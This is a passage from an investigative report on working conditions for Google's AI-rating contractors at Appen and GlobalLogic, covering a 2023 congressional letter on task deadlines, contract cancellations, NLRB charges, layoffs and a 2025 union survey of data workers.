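Google could find out more easily than any outside researcher whether short deadlines made ratings worse, because raters worked in its own portal. On 13 September 2023, eight members of Congress asked Google and eight other companies whether they made sure workers had enough time.

### The lawmakers' letter

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington led the group, which also included Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. They wrote to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI, IBM and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was due at a Senate forum on AI the same day, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Representative Jayapal's office, 2023).

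The connection to Stackhouse is indirect. Neither of the senators he had written to signed the new letter, and the signatories did not name him or cite what he wrote. In the text published by Senator Markey's office (2023), they cited the union's 16 May post as a source for both workers' lack of time and the broader claim that poor working conditions can make AI less accurate. They also cited Fast Company's article on the six dismissals as evidence that employers often penalize organizing. The letter shows that the union's publicity had reached Congress, but it adds no independent support for the claim about time, because the lawmakers repeated that claim without checking it.

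In question 6b, the lawmakers asked whether each company had a process to ensure that the time allotted to a task was "sufficient from a product accuracy standpoint", and asked it to describe the process or explain why it had none. They also asked whether companies ran trials to estimate how long a task would take, and whether workers flagged for suspension by an algorithm could always appeal to a human. They defined "your company" to include contractors and subcontractors, so Google could not properly answer by pointing out that Appen employed the raters.

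The lawmakers requested written replies by 11 October but did not issue a subpoena. For its article *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers*, Computer Weekly asked all nine companies about their replies. Scale AI confirmed that it had sent one but would not discuss it. Microsoft said it had nothing to share. The other seven, including Google, did not respond to the magazine, though they may have answered Congress. Jayapal did not tell the magazine whether she was satisfied with the answers.

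In a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on 24 October, 24 worker and civil society groups said the companies had "failed to adequately answer". The letter, published by TechEquity Collaborative (2023), does not quote or describe any answer, so it is unclear whether Google ignored question 6b or answered it vaguely. The Alphabet Workers Union, which signed the letter, was not a neutral party.

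Most of the groups' letter is about other topics, such as surveillance in Amazon's warehouses and the use of software to fire people. The groups asked Congress to protect the health, safety and wages of people who do data work for AI. They did not repeat the main point of Stackhouse's warning five months earlier, that hurrying raters makes a chatbot less reliable.

### The end of Appen's contract

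On 20 January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending its contract with the company and that all work would stop by 19 March. In *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024), a notice to investors, Appen attributed the decision to a "strategic review process" at Google and said it had not known about the decision beforehand. Google said it wanted its dealings with suppliers to be as efficient as possible.

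Google had brought Appen $82.8 million in 2023. Within weeks Appen drew up further cost cuts, which it announced in *Update on cost management* (2024). Its revenue fell by 14.2% in 2024, mainly because it lost Google's business, according to its *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025). Revenue from its other customers rose by 16%, largely because of generative AI projects.

In *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that the end of Google's contract with Appen would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada, and complained that they would get no severance pay. Toni Allen, the union's secretary, called the raters "a canary in the AI coal mine". The union did not accuse Google of ending the contract to punish the raters.

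No published evidence links Google's decision to Stackhouse's letter. The decision came eight months after the letter and ended all of Appen's Google projects worldwide, which would be a drastic response to one American rater's complaint. The raters' pay campaign might have mattered more, since it had made Appen's labor more expensive. But Google was also using a contractor that paid its raters more than Appen did, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for cheaper workers. The six reinstated raters could do Google work through Appen for less than nine more months.

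### The "super raters" at GlobalLogic

That better-paying contractor was GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), an article for The Nation, follows Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. He started on 1 May 2023 as one of the first 25 "super raters", a grade for people who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate. Stackhouse's letter is dated two weeks later, so Google's use of better-educated raters did not begin as a response to him.

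Levario graded and rewrote AI answers, and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, then brought in staffing agencies to find more.

Generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, while super raters earned $20 or more for much the same work. People hired through the agencies earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues. Levario was classified as temporary for his first year, without paid leave or holiday pay. He later got a small raise with a promotion, but 70% of the other workers the company promoted got no raise.

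Better-qualified raters also faced time limits. A worker at Digitive, one of the agencies, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts for Google projects all day, with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of her speed. Five minutes is longer than the limits Stackhouse described, but Michelle Curtis had considered it impossible to handle an answer about the Civil War in that time.

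In an interview with the media organization More Perfect Union, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said that raters who didn't know something had instructions to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes" instead of doing their own research. If Google or GlobalLogic gave this instruction for checking Gemini's answers, it could do more damage than a short deadline, because raters who all consult Gemini will tend to approve the same false statements. But this is one worker's account, and the instruction may have applied only to some tasks.

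Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to pass questions outside their expertise to someone who knew more. It then told them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which cite a TechCrunch report. The change probably helped raters finish more tasks, but a rater who understands only part of a medical answer may miss the most important part.

An example from the survey shows how hard such judgements are. An evaluator at Cynet, another agency, saw the model suggest that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called this "completely false". Yet the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline rated ginkgo as probably helpful for the condition, based on limited evidence, and few people without medical training would find that guideline in five minutes. The evaluator was right to worry about people treating themselves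 on a chatbot's advice, but a neurologist might have scored the answer differently.

### Pay, dismissals and layoffs

The dispute that reached the labor board was about pay and the right to discuss it. On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send a survey about pay and conditions to about 1,800 colleagues. Two weeks later the company announced a new policy for those channels.

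Fraizer describes the policy as a ban on using the channels during working hours. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union alleged a ban on discussing wages there, while other subjects unrelated to work remained acceptable. US law may allow an employer to stop all chatter during work, but an employer who permits talk about films and pets must also permit talk about working conditions. In a recording that supports the union's version, a manager encourages employees to share memes and jokes but says that discussing "money and days off" with everyone is not appropriate at work.

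Levario complained to Hitachi the day after the manager spoke at the meeting. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied the following Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock. The company later dismissed Michael Bailey, a super rater who had shared with union members a recording of his own disciplinary meeting. It also dismissed a worker who had warned colleagues that they might lose the right to join the union if they took on management duties.

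On 18 February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge over Levario's dismissal and the policy. The union named GlobalLogic and Hitachi as joint employers but not Google, which it had named in the Appen case. Google told Bloomberg that the workers "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. It had responded similarly about Appen. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment to Bloomberg and declined to comment to The Nation.

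Appen's raters had their jobs back nine days after the union filed charges. The GlobalLogic cases have moved far more slowly. President Trump dismissed a member of the labor board in January 2025, which left it with too few members to decide cases. The public docket for the February charge, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), still showed the case as open that December. A second NLRB docket of the same name, for a charge the union filed on 30 May over an allegedly unlawful discharge, showed that case as open in April 2026. Neither docket lists a ruling.

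The NLRB was deciding cases again by 8 April 2026, when it ruled that Google was a joint employer of help-desk and content staff at the contractor Accenture and ordered it to bargain with the union. The board refused to reopen the question of Google's status because Google had raised, or could have raised, its objections in an earlier proceeding. *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google still denied being the employer and planned to appeal. The ruling did not cover raters, though it may encourage the union to name Google again. Even a lasting victory would not stop Google from ending a contract. Shannon Wait, a former data center worker who now organizes raters for the union, told Fraizer that Google's use of contractors was "a union-busting tool in and of itself".

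Meanwhile, GlobalLogic had cut the number of raters working on Google's products by roughly 400 between January and May 2025, to about 1,400. Wired magazine reported more than 200 layoffs in August. AFP (2025), the French news agency, reported almost 250 in September, after several workers had complained about pay differences. The order of events does not prove retaliation, and these layoffs are harder to tie to the complaints than Levario's dismissal because they affected so many people and followed earlier cuts.

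Some raters suspected that AI was taking over their work. A Digitive trainer on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". The trainer could not see how Google used the results, but if Google was automating some ratings, it would have needed fewer people whether or not they complained.

| | Appen's raters in 2023 | GlobalLogic's raters in 2025 |
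|---|---|---|
| Google products | Search and Bard | Gemini and other AI products |
| Qualifications | Often no expertise in the subject | Usually a master's degree or doctorate for super raters |
| Hourly pay | $14 to $14.50 | From $16 for generalists and $20 for super raters, but less through agencies |
| Reported time limits | As little as two or three minutes | Five minutes for some fact-checking |
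| Companies named in the first charge | Google and Appen | GlobalLogic and Hitachi |
| Google's position | Appen was the employer | Hitachi was the employer |

### The 2025 survey of data workers

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity is the broadest evidence that time pressure was not limited to Appen. The researchers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union before circulating it more widely. They collected responses from 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of those who had said they were willing to talk, for about an hour each.

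The survey probably attracted workers with grievances, and it came from a union that already had a view on the subject. When the union published the results on 30 September, its president, Parul Koul, said they confirmed what members "have been telling us for years", according to the union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). However, a better sample would have been hard to get, because nobody has a list of the country's data workers and many have signed agreements that make them wary of talking about their jobs.

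Only about 110 of the 160 workers had an estimated time to meet, so the "more than half" who found it was often too short could be as few as 56 people. The researchers do not report how many of these worked on Google products. They measured whether workers felt rushed, but did not check ratings against correct answers to see how many mistakes workers made.

The researchers also report that 87% of respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks they felt inadequately trained for. That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. Counting only those who got such tasks at least several times a week gives 46%, which is still a large share.

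Pay had barely risen for many workers. The part-time employees in the survey earned a median of $14.60 an hour, ten cents more than Stackhouse earned when he made his statement in September 2023. Across the whole sample, the median was 29 paid hours a week, the same as Appen's old cap.

The interviews also show that the problem extended beyond Google's contractors. A former worker at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker was not paid for it. On another, workers had two hours to make an AI system fail and were not paid if they didn't succeed. Losing pay for work already done is an even stronger reason to submit something before time runs out than the risk of losing future work, which Appen raters faced if they overran. Only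 Scale AI confirmed to Computer Weekly that it had answered the lawmakers' letter, but neither the company nor the lawmakers appear to have published what it told them about task times.
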